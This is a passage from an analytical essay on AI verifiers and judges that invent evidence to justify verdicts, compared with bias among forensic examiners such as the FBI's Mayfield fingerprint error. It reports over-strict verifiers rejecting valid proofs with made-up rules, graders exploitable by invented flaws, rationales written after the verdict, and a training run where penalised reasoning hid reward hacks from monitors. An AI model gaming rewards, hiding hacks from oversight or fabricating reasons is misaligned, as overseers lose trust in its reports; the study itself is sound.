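The meta-verifier's training had the same loophole. Its reward depended on its format and on how close its grade was to the experts' grade, so it could give a bad analysis a low grade for an imaginary fault and still earn the full reward. This matters less than it would for the verifier, because the verifier's training used the meta-verifier's grade but not its reasons.

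In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues also replaced the human scores with automatic ones. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier assessed every analysis that reported a problem. If majority votes confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof received their score. If no reported problem was confirmed, the proof received a score of 1. An invented flaw confirmed by most of the assessments would therefore have become a training label. They state that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

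Mathematicians marked the finished system's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The system would probably not have done so well if its verifier had constantly reported imaginary errors to the proof-writer. The proofs for the fully solved problems also passed all 64 of the verifier's checks, so it raised no false alarms on those proofs. But the system kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it ran out of rounds, which selects the proofs least likely to provoke a false alarm.

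### Right rejections with the wrong reasons

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured verifiers' reasons against a better standard, expert notes that DeepSeek's meta-verifier did not have. Eleven models judged 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral difficulty, and for each proof an expert had noted where it went wrong and why. The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each model's analysis with those notes and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was one of the worst verifiers in the study when it had to find the errors itself, so checking an analysis against an expert's notes is evidently much easier.

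The table gives six of the models, all of which have newer successors.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs when reasons count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
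| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |

Across all eleven models, the score on invalid proofs fell by an average of 12.3 points when the reasons also had to be right. That understates how often the reasons were faulty, because a rejection whose reasons barely match the expert's still earns half a point. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the average credit per correct rejection, which is about 0.75 for GPT-5.5 and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude missed most of the invalid proofs, but its reasons for rejecting the others were usually right.

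These results don't show how often models invent flaws. An average credit of 0.75 could mean that GPT-5.5 had poor reasons for almost none of its correct rejections, or for half of them. A poor match can also mean that the model missed the fatal error and named a real but less serious one.

The wrongly rejected proofs are more informative, because a valid proof can't contain the fatal flaw a model names. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. The omission is usually real, but the verifier has made up the rule against it. The judge in the previous section did something similar when it marked down editing macros for not being "meaningful".

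The required answer format may encourage verifiers to invent evidence. Verifiers in the study had to list specific errors, and the grader inferred the verdict mainly from that list. An empty list counted as a verdict that the proof was correct. A model that suspected an error but couldn't locate it therefore had to name one anyway or pass the proof.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier from the open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B and compared the two kinds of reward directly. The verifier rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when the reward depended on the verdict alone, and 72.1% when it also depended on the reasons. Acceptance of valid proofs barely changed (65.5% and 66.1%). Expert labels determined which verdicts were right, so this result avoids the circularity in DeepSeek's. But the test had only 94 proofs, so a five-point difference amounts to a few proofs.

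A further step in the training supports the calculation about flawed proofs. Kong and colleagues added more difficult examples, most of which contained errors. The verifier then rejected more of the invalid proofs (79.8%) but accepted only 56.8% of the valid ones. After they added about 1,200 repaired, valid proofs, acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%. A verifier seems to learn how often proofs are wrong and to rely on that instead of finding the error. The researchers measured only its verdicts at this stage, so the results don't show what it wrote when it rejected a valid proof.

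### Reasons written after the verdict

Since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers have suspected that a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

It is hard to tell when an ordinary language model decides on its verdict. It is easier with LLaDA-8B, the small diffusion model from the first section, because it can fill in the positions of its answer in any order. Devasier tracked when the verdict appeared as LLaDA checked claims. The model settled on a verdict within the first few steps, even when told to write the justification first, and filled in most of the justification later.

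If the justification were mere decoration, it would make no difference to hold the verdict back until more of the text was in place. Devasier tried this and accuracy fell sharply:

| Share of the text written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The model often had the right verdict at first and reversed it as small mistakes accumulated in the justification. The first quarter of the justification did no harm, probably because it was mostly formatting. These justifications were limited to about 48 tokens, a sentence or two, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason for pages before answering.

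LLaDA's verdict and its reasons therefore influenced each other. The early verdict came before the reasons, but bad reasons could also overturn a correct verdict. To test the second effect separately, Devasier took the justifications LLaDA had written when forced to give wrong verdicts, removed words such as "true" and "false", and asked the same model for a new verdict. Accuracy was 57.3% with these justifications and 97.1% with justifications written by people.

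One of those bad justifications contained the false confirmation date for Amy Coney Barrett. When LLaDA later read that justification, with no verdict forced on it, it again judged the claim false. Another justification concerned the claim that the UN had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. The evidence said the region had never been on the Security Council's agenda, but LLaDA treated "never listed" as "removed", and that mistake also carried over into the new verdict.

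Invented evidence is a serious problem for any system that passes one verifier's rationale to another. The second verifier may receive a specific claim that sounds checkable, with no sign that the first made it up to defend a verdict.

With the bad justifications in place, LLaDA still judged 73.4% of false claims correctly but only 17.2% of true ones, so they led it to reject true claims much more often than to accept false ones. The false notes in Brown and colleagues' study usually had a similarly uneven effect. This similarity may be a coincidence, since LLaDA could lean towards "false" whenever a justification is muddled.

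Devasier also warns that the findings may not apply to other kinds of model. For ordinary models, the best evidence that the verdict comes before the reasons is still Haverals and Martin's finding that judges reversed their standards when swapped labels changed their choice. Both studies indicate that models can write reasons to fit a verdict, but neither shows how often a current model has decided before it starts its visible explanation.

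### Deference to a suggested answer

Deference is the best documented of the four explanations, but it explains wrong verdicts much better than it explains invented evidence. In Brown and colleagues' study, human readers attributed most of the harmful flips to over-trust and few to fabrication. A judge that defers can cite the expert, as the migration judge did, so it doesn't need to invent evidence.

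A judge may be more likely to invent evidence when it can't cite the expert as its reason. If it must name the requirement the work failed, or the step where a proof breaks down, it can't write "the reviewer thought so." This would fit how the hidden test and the "meaningful" macros developed from guesses about what the reviewer had seen. It is only a hypothesis, because Brown and colleagues didn't vary what the judge had to write. One could test it by giving the same false note to judges using two different report forms, only one of which accepts "I found no specific fault, but I am relying on the review" as an answer.

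Even a very strong suggestion doesn't always make a model argue for the wrong verdict. LLaDA often argued for the correct verdict even when the wrong one was already written into its answer, which is a stronger suggestion than any expert's note.

A model can also defer to its own earlier work. Shao and colleagues found that when their proof-writer had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward so that 76% came from the quality of the proof and 24% from the quality of the self-assessment. A worthless proof with an accurate account of its flaws could then receive a reward of 0.24, while the same proof with a claim of success received nothing. They report that after training, the model typically identified the real problems in proofs it could not complete, but they don't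 say how often it failed to.

Nor can deference be a complete explanation. GPT-5.5 rejected its 95 valid proofs without any note, label or earlier score to mislead it.

### A firm but outdated belief

Most controlled studies give the verifier a misleading hint from outside, but in the Gemini 3 incident the error came from the model itself, which treated the year as still 2024. A matching experiment would give models true reports of events after their training data ends, then count how often they wrongly call the reports fake and how often they invent signs of forgery. The experiments below measure only parts of the problem.

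One part of the evidence concerns how far a model's idea of the present lags behind the actual date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examined OLMo 2, a now-dated family of open models whose training data runs to about 2023. The models had to complete sentences such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of". The base versions, which have learned only to continue text, gave the current answer for 4% of prompts and a real but older answer for 81%. For the other 15%, they named no valid host or title-holder.

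"Current" here meant current when the training data ended, so the models were out of date even relative to their training data. A plausible reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the latest Olympics has had the least time to accumulate text when the data ends. Chatbots should do better than base models because they have further training and often receive today's date in their instructions. But a correct date in the system prompt doesn't always fix the problem, as Gemini 3's edits in the second section showed.

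Models can also be wrong about where their own knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates a model's cutoff by asking it about events from different dates and looking for the point at which its answers get worse. Grok-4, an older model, answered well about events up to late 2024, but when asked directly, it gave November 2023 as the end of its training data. A model that makes this mistake might treat a year of events covered by its training data as if they were still in the future.

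Simple arithmetic shows how a wrong belief about the date could persist despite a lot of contrary evidence. Suppose a model puts the odds that the year is 2025, rather than 2024, at 1 to 99, and a user shows it a convincing article dated 2025. Suppose also that such an article is ten times as likely to turn up if the year is 2025 as it is if someone is forging articles in 2024. The odds rise to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A second, independent article would raise the probability to about 50%, and a third would raise it to about 91%, so three articles should be enough to correct the date.

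But the articles aren't independent evidence if the user might be faking them. Someone who can fake one article can fake three, so the second and third add almost nothing and the probability stays near 9%. This may be why giving Gemini 3 more articles didn't help but turning on its own search did, since the user didn't control the search results. The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that Gemini 3 reasoned this way.

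The arithmetic can justify doubt about an article, but it doesn't explain why a model would find "dead giveaways" in a genuine thumbnail. One of the other causes must also be at work, such as a habit of writing the kind of reasons that usually accompany the word "fake".

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), the researchers wanted a language model to judge claims about events it didn't know. They asked it about 20 events, kept eight that appeared to have happened after its training data ended, and gave it 800 AI-written false claims about those eight. For each claim, the model gave a verdict and a stated basis for it.

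The final set had 240 false claims and 40 true ones. For 122 of the false claims, the model reported that general knowledge was enough to refute them. For example, rejecting the claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips doesn't require this year's news. For another 108, the model reported no reliable basis for its verdict. Its knowledge could support only "uncertain" on those, so a confident "false" with specific reasons would be a good place to look for fabrication. The 40 true claims would show whether the model also rejects things that really happened.

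This method has a weakness, which its designers acknowledge. They relied on the model's own reports to establish what it didn't know, and the training cutoff Grok-4 reported was off by about a year. Using events that happened after the model's release would be better.

Such an experiment should also state the correct date in half of the runs and omit it in the other half. If the false accusations disappeared when the prompt included the date, the model's outdated belief would be their cause. If they became rarer but still came with invented signs of forgery, the outdated belief would explain the verdicts but not the invented evidence.

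### The risk in rewarding rationales

Rewarding good reasons and penalising bad ones can go wrong, even though it is the obvious remedy if training that ignores reasons leaves room for invented ones. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident in a training run at Google. A penalty for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade without properly doing the task, also fell unintentionally on the model's written reasoning.

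Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any product. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

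If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Most hacks still left some trace in the reasoning, but judging the run by its vocabulary would have suggested that hacking had dropped by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often, though it comes from a single pair of runs.

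A verifier could learn the same lesson. Suppose a developer penalises it whenever its rationale says that it followed a reviewer's opinion. The verifier could stop following such opinions, or it could keep following them and give another reason. Either change would avoid the penalty, and changing the wording may well be easier to learn. The judges in the third section left cues out of their explanations even without such training, so a developer would have trouble telling which change the verifier had made.

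Meta-verification is safer in one important respect than Google's penalty, which discouraged the model from truthfully admitting that it was taking a shortcut. Meta-verification penalises false statements about a proof, which can be checked against the proof. The verifier can avoid the penalty honestly by naming a real flaw, or by passing the proof if it can't find one. Shao and colleagues also applied the reward to the verifier's final analysis and not to the reasoning before it, which is compatible with Google's policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. But the same model writes the reasoning and the analysis, so habits learned in one may spread to the other.

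The remaining danger is criticisms that are hard to check. A meta-verifier can easily reject "step 2 divides by zero" when step 2 contains no division. It will have more trouble with "step 2 lacks sufficient justification", because sufficiency is a matter of degree. In the earlier formula, a vague complaint has a higher q, the chance of getting past the meta-verifier, so training would favour it over a precise invention. GPT-5.5's 94 overly strict rejections are complaints of roughly this kind. There is no evidence that rewarding rationales produced them, but a developer who did reward rationales could see fewer invented flaws but more unreasonable strictness.

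To check for this, developers could have mathematicians mark a random sample of the verifier's analyses, counting vague complaints separately from imaginary errors, and never use those marks in training. If the meta-verifier's grades kept rising while the mathematicians' marks stayed flat, the verifier would be learning to satisfy its grader.

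## Experiments on bias in forensic examiners

Forensic examiners also find details to fit a verdict. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from a terrorist attack to the wrong man, and its chart of the match included five features that did not exist on the finger that left the print. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, examines the error feature by feature. Investigators could do this because the Spanish police found the person who had left the print, which often doesn't happen after a false match.

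### How a fingerprint examiner works

An examiner usually compares a *latent print*, which somebody left by accident, with an *exemplar* from a known person. The latent print is often a smudged fragment, while the exemplar is usually much clearer because an official took it under controlled conditions. Examiners look mainly for *minutiae*, the points where a ridge of skin ends, splits in two or forms a dot. A full fingerprint may have 75 to 175 of them. Some examiners also use much smaller details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges, but these can look different in two prints of the same finger.

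The FBI and many other laboratories follow ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification). The Inspector General's background chapter describes how it worked in 2004. In the analysis, the examiner studies the latent print alone and decides which features are real and which come from smearing, pressure or a fold in the surface. In the comparison, the examiner puts the two prints side by side. In the evaluation, the examiner concludes that they came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the evidence is inconclusive. A single difference that the examiner can't explain rules out a match. In the verification, a second examiner looks at the prints.

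Examiners analyze the latent print first because it is less clear than the exemplar. An examiner who has already seen a sharp exemplar knows where a feature ought to be, and may then see it in a blur. A textbook cited in the FBI's procedures warns against "seeing things that are not there". But during the comparison, the examiner returns to the latent print repeatedly, and some examiners consider it normal to revise their first reading then. An expected verdict can also affect the evaluation, when the examiner decides whether each mismatch is a real difference or just distortion.

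In 2004, the FBI's verifiers knew that a colleague had declared a match, but not which features the colleague had relied on. They only had to write "verified" with a signature and date to record their agreement. The FBI also did not require the first examiner to write down what the latent print showed before looking at the exemplar.

### The Mayfield misidentification

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent it abroad for help. A computer search of the FBI's files produced 20 candidates. On 19 March an FBI examiner, Terry Green, concluded that the print belonged to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit agreed.

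The Spanish police reported on 13 April that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its examiners and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May an independent expert appointed by the court agreed with the FBI, but that same day the Spanish police identified the print as belonging to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. According to a later report by the Inspector General, Mayfield spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI formally apologised.

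Part of the explanation is that Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints were, by a rare coincidence, alike. Green had charted 15 minutiae that the latent print seemed to share with Mayfield's, and ten of them also corresponded at least roughly to minutiae on Daoud's finger. The computer search made such a coincidence more likely because it picked out the closest prints from files covering more than 47 million people. The closest wrong print is the one an examiner is most likely to mistake for a match.

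The other five minutiae had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. In the chapter on the causes of the error, the Inspector General concludes that the latent print, taken alone, gave little or no reason to see a feature in any of those places. Two were at the edge of the print, where the ridges seemed to end only because the impression stopped. One was a gap in a ridge that continued on the other side. The last two were unclear. Green had not marked any of the five before seeing Mayfield's print.

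These details are fabricated evidence in the sense used here, though nobody found any intent to deceive. There was a real blur or gap at each spot, but Green's interpretation of it came from the exemplar, much as the idea of a hidden test came from the false note in Brown and colleagues' study of AI judges.

Green also reinterpreted features that did exist. He had coded seven minutiae in the latent print for the computer search before he saw Mayfield's print, so his first reading was on record. He later changed five of the seven. Three splits became ridge endings, one ending became a split, and another ending moved by one ridge. Every change brought the latent print closer to Mayfield's. Examiners sometimes guess whether a faint point is an ending or a split when they code it, so some revision is reasonable, but Daoud's finger showed that Green's first reading had been right for four of the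 five minutiae he changed.

None of the smallest details that the examiners relied on, such as pores, dots and edge shapes, corresponded to anything in Daoud's prints. The unit chief had found one pair of dots in a Mayfield exemplar "very persuasive", but the dots were missing from another impression of the same finger taken the same day and from prints taken at an arrest in 1985. The examiners also counted small details that agreed with Mayfield's print and disregarded the many that didn't, which is an example of selecting only favourable evidence, as described in the first section.

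The whole upper left part of the latent print did not match Mayfield's fingerprint either. The examiners attributed this to a separate touch, perhaps by another finger or another person, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap between that part and the rest of the print. Each of their explanations for a mismatch was plausible by itself, but together they required too many coincidences.

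A safeguard based on counting features would not have helped. The FBI required a supervisor's written approval for any match based on fewer than 12 minutiae. The ten real correspondences alone would have triggered that rule, but five nonexistent ones raised the total to 15. Even if the rule had applied, the supervisor would probably have been the unit chief, who agreed with the match.

### What the verifiers knew

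A panel of outside experts brought in by the FBI blamed the failed verification on the verifiers' knowledge of the first verdict, and described the later examinations as "tainted". The unit chief, who was not the formal verifier, also admitted that his respect for the first two examiners had biased his own review.

The Inspector General was more cautious and did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. One reason was that the formal verifier, John Massey, declined to be interviewed and left no notes of his reasoning. Colleagues also described him as independent, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. In addition, the court's expert, Kenneth Moses, made the same mistake even though he was not a colleague of the FBI examiners.

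Moses's agreement is good evidence that pressure from colleagues was not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence that knowing the FBI's verdict made no difference, because Moses knew it too. By his own account, after he found eight matching minutiae, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The similarity of the prints and the FBI's verdict both inclined him toward a match, and a single case isn't enough to separate their effects.

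The examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when they declared the match, though many people suspected that his religion had led the FBI to him. They learned it during the investigation that followed, along with the fact that he had represented a convicted terrorist, and the Inspector General concluded that this information probably made them less willing to reconsider. The original error therefore did not require prejudicial information about the suspect. Mayfield's fingerprint, the exemplar, was enough, because the examiners let it change their reading of the latent print. They still had to see the exemplar, which is *task-relevant information*, meaning information an examiner needs in order to reach a conclusion from the evidence itself.

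### What examiners change after seeing the exemplar

In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) measured how often this happens among 170 practising examiners. Each received 22 pairs of prints from a pool of 320. The software showed the latent print first, and the examiner marked its features, rated its clarity and judged whether it was usable. If so, the exemplar appeared beside it. Examiners could then revise their marks, and the software recorded every change. A mark counted as added if no earlier mark lay within half a millimetre, about the width of a ridge.

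Examiners had added or deleted minutiae in 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match, and every examiner revised their markings on at least some prints. Even among matches based on eight or fewer shared minutiae, most included some that the examiner had added after seeing the exemplar. Changes were less common when examiners ruled out a match or reached no conclusion.

Most of these revisions probably weren't mistakes. A good exemplar can direct attention to a real feature that the examiner missed, and following the ridges for longer will reveal more features. Examiners had judged some latent prints useful only for ruling people out, but when the exemplar came from the same finger, they correctly declared a match in 26% of those cases. In the researchers' earlier work, which did not require examiners to mark features, the figure was only 1.8%. The rate may have been higher here because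 marking features persuades examiners that they have enough of them, but the two studies may differ in other ways.

Examiners added more features when the prints came from the same finger, but the study can't be used to determine how many of those features existed. Ulery and colleagues give another reason to expect more additions in these cases. An examiner who sees a possible alignment keeps looking and gets suggestions from the exemplar, while one who finds no alignment has little reason to revise anything.

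Only one of the matches was false. In that case, the examiner changed the markings drastically and added almost all of the matching minutiae after seeing the exemplar. This closely resembles Green's five extra points, though it is a single case. Nine in ten correct matches also involved changes, so a laboratory that treated every revision as a warning would flag far too many correct matches. The extent of the revision may be more informative.

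Ulery and colleagues also cite an older account of British examiners, who then had to find 16 matching points before reporting an identification. After reaching an "inner conviction", the examiners would use the exemplar to "tease the points out" of the latent print. The rule was meant to make the verdict depend on the evidence, but examiners who were already convinced still had to find enough points to reach 16. The AI verifiers in the previous section that had to list an error before they could reject a proof were in a similar position.

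### Old matches under a misleading story

The best-known experiment on forensic bias tested whether context could change examiners' verdicts. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had judged to be a clear match in a real case about five years earlier. The experts had an average of 17 years of experience. Two other examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

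The experts had agreed to be tested within the next 12 months, but did not know when. A colleague then handed each of them a pair of prints from their own past work and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The colleague asked for a fresh opinion and told them to ignore the background and look only at the prints. They could take as long as they liked and use their normal equipment.

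Only one expert called the pair a match again. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Charlton, a fingerprint examiner, had been certain that no expert would change a decision, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

Five people is a very small sample, and the experiment had no control group of experts who re-examined old matches without any story. That matters because examiners sometimes change their verdicts anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) put the rate at about 10% when the same examiner sees the same prints again, citing *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012). If each of the five experts had a 10% chance of changing the verdict, four or more would do so only about once in 2,200 such experiments.

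The 10% figure is an average. Ulery and colleagues found that decisions were very stable for some pairs of prints and very unstable for others, mostly borderline ones. If all five pairs had been so difficult that each verdict had a 50% chance of changing, four or more would change about 19% of the time. That assumption seems too pessimistic, because the experts had originally called the matches definite and two other examiners had agreed. The story very likely changed at least some of the verdicts, but five cases are too few to show how many experts would change theirs.

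Dror and colleagues defend the sample size with a different calculation. If they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the additional ones had changed a verdict, around 10% of the total would still have been susceptible, which they consider a serious problem. But this assumes that the story caused all four changes. One would expect a rate of about 10% even without a story, so the argument doesn't replace a control group.

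The story was also unusually strong, because the experts heard that the FBI had got this same comparison wrong. That is much like telling an AI judge that a senior expert has already rejected the work. Dror and colleagues acknowledge the story's strength and call for subtler tests. In their earlier experiments with students, an emotional story affected judgments of unclear prints but had little effect on judgments of clear ones.

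The paper reports only verdicts, which is the larger gap for the question of invented evidence. Under the FBI's rules, an examiner who excludes a match must have found a real difference between the prints. If the pairs did match, three experts either saw differences that weren't there or mistook distortion for a real difference, but nobody recorded which.

### A DNA mixture without the case file

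Many people consider DNA analysis more objective than fingerprinting. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, tested this belief with a mixture of several people's DNA from a gang rape case in the US state of Georgia. One of the attackers had named other men in return for a lighter sentence. State law required evidence to corroborate his testimony, so the prosecution depended heavily on the DNA. The original analysts concluded that they could not exclude one of the men he had named.

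Dror and Hampikian gave the same laboratory data to 17 other analysts, who all worked at one accredited government laboratory and followed the same guidelines. These analysts received the technical information they needed but not the story of the case. Only one agreed that the man could not be excluded. Four called the evidence inconclusive and 12 excluded him. (The paper's discussion gives 14 for the last group, but that would make 19 analysts, so it must be a misprint.)

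The spread of answers is good evidence that interpreting this mixture required judgment, but the evidence of bias is much weaker. The researchers did not randomly assign analysts to work with or without the case context, and the only conclusion reached with that context was the one from the original case. The original analysts might have differed from the 17 in training or in how cautious they were about excluding someone. Dror and Hampikian conclude that the context "appears to have influenced" the interpretation, but they also acknowledge how hard it is to draw conclusions from real casework.

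Analysts can also disagree widely when no one has given them a misleading story. The paper cites work by the geneticist John Butler, who sent identical data from a DNA mixture to many laboratories. One laboratory estimated the rarity of the matching profile at 1 in 434,600, and another at about 1 in 1.2 quadrillion, a more than two-billion-fold difference. Experiments on bias have to separate it from this ordinary disagreement, just as experiments on AI judges have to account for changes between identical runs.

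### How strong the overall case is

In Cooper and Meterko's 2019 systematic review, most studies that gave practitioners or trainees information about the suspect or the crime found some effect on their conclusions. Training may give some protection against this bias. In one experiment on the verification stage, context influenced both fingerprint specialists and novices, but it influenced the novices more.

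One dispute about forensic pathologists is over what counts as bias. In 2021 Dror and colleagues gave pathologists identical medical findings about a dead child. The pathologists were more likely to call the death a homicide when the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than when the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. The researchers described the child's race and caretaker as irrelevant to a medical decision.

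Many pathologists objected, with good reason, that they have to consider the circumstances of a death when they classify it as an accident or a homicide. Who was looking after the child may therefore be relevant, but the child's race should not be. The experiment changed both together, so it can't show which one influenced the verdicts. It does show that one has to define the examiner's task before calling information irrelevant. For example, a pathologist asked only what injury caused the death has less need to know who the caregiver was.

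The evidence shows that context can change the verdicts of experienced examiners, particularly when the material is unclear. There is too little evidence to estimate a general rate, and even less on how often examiners report features that don't exist. Measuring that frequency requires knowing which features are real, as investigators did once they had Daoud's prints.

### How examiners compare with AI judges

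Examiners get cues from detectives, colleagues and the case file, much as AI judges get them from users, earlier scores and other models. The exemplar is also a source of cues, but it is harder to remove because it is part of the evidence. An AI verifier has the same problem when it compares a photograph with its caption, or a proof with a model solution. It cannot compare the photograph with the caption if the caption is removed, so it would have to describe the photograph before reading the caption.

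The order of evidence can matter for both people and models. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, both now outdated, six simplified criminal cases from an earlier study of Polish lawyers and laypeople. Each case had the same evidence, with either the incriminating or the exonerating part first. The people had rated guilt higher when the incriminating part came last. Order also affected GPT-4o's ratings, and GPT-5.2's to a lesser extent. Asking for a provisional rating halfway through influenced the final rating too, although GPT-4o's pattern differed from the human one. This is a reason to have a verifier record observations at the early stage without giving a provisional verdict. The study did not test whether the reasons for the ratings were true.

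Examiners and AI judges may differ in how they handle observations that contradict their verdict. Green changed his observations until they supported a match. The AI judges in Brown and colleagues' study usually kept their correct observations but overruled them, and seldom invented any. This difference may come from how each had to justify a verdict. The AI judges could cite the expert's opinion as a reason, while Green had to chart matching minutiae and couldn't substitute a colleague's confidence for them.

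Neither human experts nor AI judges can be relied on to notice when something has biased them. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) describes a "bias blind spot", in which experts see bias in their colleagues but not in themselves. It also rejects the belief that experts can overcome bias through willpower. The five fingerprint experts who were told to ignore the Madrid story are a small example of willpower falling short. Among the AI judges, Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date that had swayed its choice of stories, but the judge in the database migration reported that the expert's verdict conflicted with its own checks.

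Green had little chance of noticing because, as he told the Inspector General, he did not consider his original coding of the latent print when he compared prints. He therefore never had to ask why his first reading of five points differed from his later one. The first reading was correct for four of the five.

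## How forensic laboratories shield examiners from bias

The FBI had Green's first reading of the Madrid print on file, but no rule required him to compare it with his second. Most of the procedures forensic scientists have proposed or adopted since then control what an examiner knows at each stage and require the examiner to write down an interpretation before learning more.

### Reading the DNA before seeing the suspect's profile

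A sample from a crime scene may contain DNA from several people, and some of it may be too faint to read reliably. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed that analysts finish interpreting such a sample before they see any suspect's profile. What the analyst reads is a set of *alleles*, the variants that a test detects at particular positions in the DNA. The procedure has four steps:

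1. The analyst lists the alleles in the sample, estimates how many people contributed to it, and judges how likely it is that the test missed some alleles. The record also states which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
2. The laboratory reveals the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim of a sexual assault. The analyst works out what the remaining DNA implies about the unknown person and updates the record.
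3. The laboratory calculates how common the profiles that would fit are in the population.
4. Only now does the analyst see the suspects' profiles and check them against the record.

Interpreting the sample before seeing the suspect's profile matters most when part of the sample is faint. Suppose the test shows alleles 12 and 15 clearly at one position, and 14 as a weak trace. If the suspect has 12 and 14, an analyst who knows the suspect's profile may accept the trace as real. If the suspect has 12 and 16, the same analyst may decide that the test missed the 16. Both interpretations keep the suspect as a possible source of the DNA. An analyst who had already recorded that the trace was noise and that a missing allele was unlikely would exclude the suspect in both cases.

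Krane and colleagues point out that laboratories already interpret samples without a suspect's profile whenever they have no suspect and must search a database.

### Limits on changing the first reading

Sequential unmasking lets analysts change their first interpretation as much as they like, provided they document each change. Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, object that this only makes a biased change easier to see. They don't want to ban changes either, because a suspect's sample can alert the examiner to a genuine oversight. Their version, *linear sequential unmasking*, keeps the order and restricts the revisions. They suggest several possible restrictions:

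- The examiner may change only a certain number or proportion of the original observations.
- The examiner may add observations but not delete any.
- The examiner rates each observation for confidence at the start and may revise only the tentative ones freely. Changing a confident one requires a blind review by another examiner, or the laboratory forbids it altogether.

In the Mayfield case, a ban on deletions would not have stopped Green from adding features that did not exist. A cap on changes could have stopped him, since he changed most of the points he had coded beforehand, but it would also stop an examiner who had good reasons for many changes. The confidence rule is better targeted, although it hardly covers new features unless the laboratory treats every late addition as tentative.

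An examiner could also get around the confidence rule by rating every observation as uncertain. As a partial remedy, Dror and colleagues suggest that when a print produces many low-confidence observations, several examiners read it independently and agree on what it contains before any of them sees the suspect's print.

### Putting other information in order

These two procedures suit comparisons, but a pathologist examining a body may have nothing to compare it with. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, for forensic decisions of every kind. The examiner starts with the evidence itself, never receives irrelevant information, and receives the rest in an order that depends on three criteria:

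- **Biasing power:** how strongly the information could push the examiner towards a conclusion. Less biasing information comes first.
- **Objectivity:** how much its meaning varies from one person to another. More objective information comes first.
- **Relevance:** how much the conclusion depends on it. Essential information comes first.

*Operation makalu air crash* applies the criteria to identifying dead people by their teeth. A photograph of the teeth should come before a dental chart, because a chart contains somebody's interpretation. Records of fillings and crowns should come before a history of gum disease, which is less useful for identification. Asking relatives whether the dead man had lost his upper right tooth is strongly biasing, because the question suggests the answer.

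The criteria can conflict. A suspect's fingerprint is essential and fairly objective, but strongly biasing. The rule that examiners study the evidence first settles that case, but the laboratory has to use its judgment in others. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, describes a worksheet for making these judgments. The analyst rates each piece of information from 1 to 5 on the criteria and plans how to handle it. Two analysts may give different ratings, but a colleague can see the ratings and dispute them.

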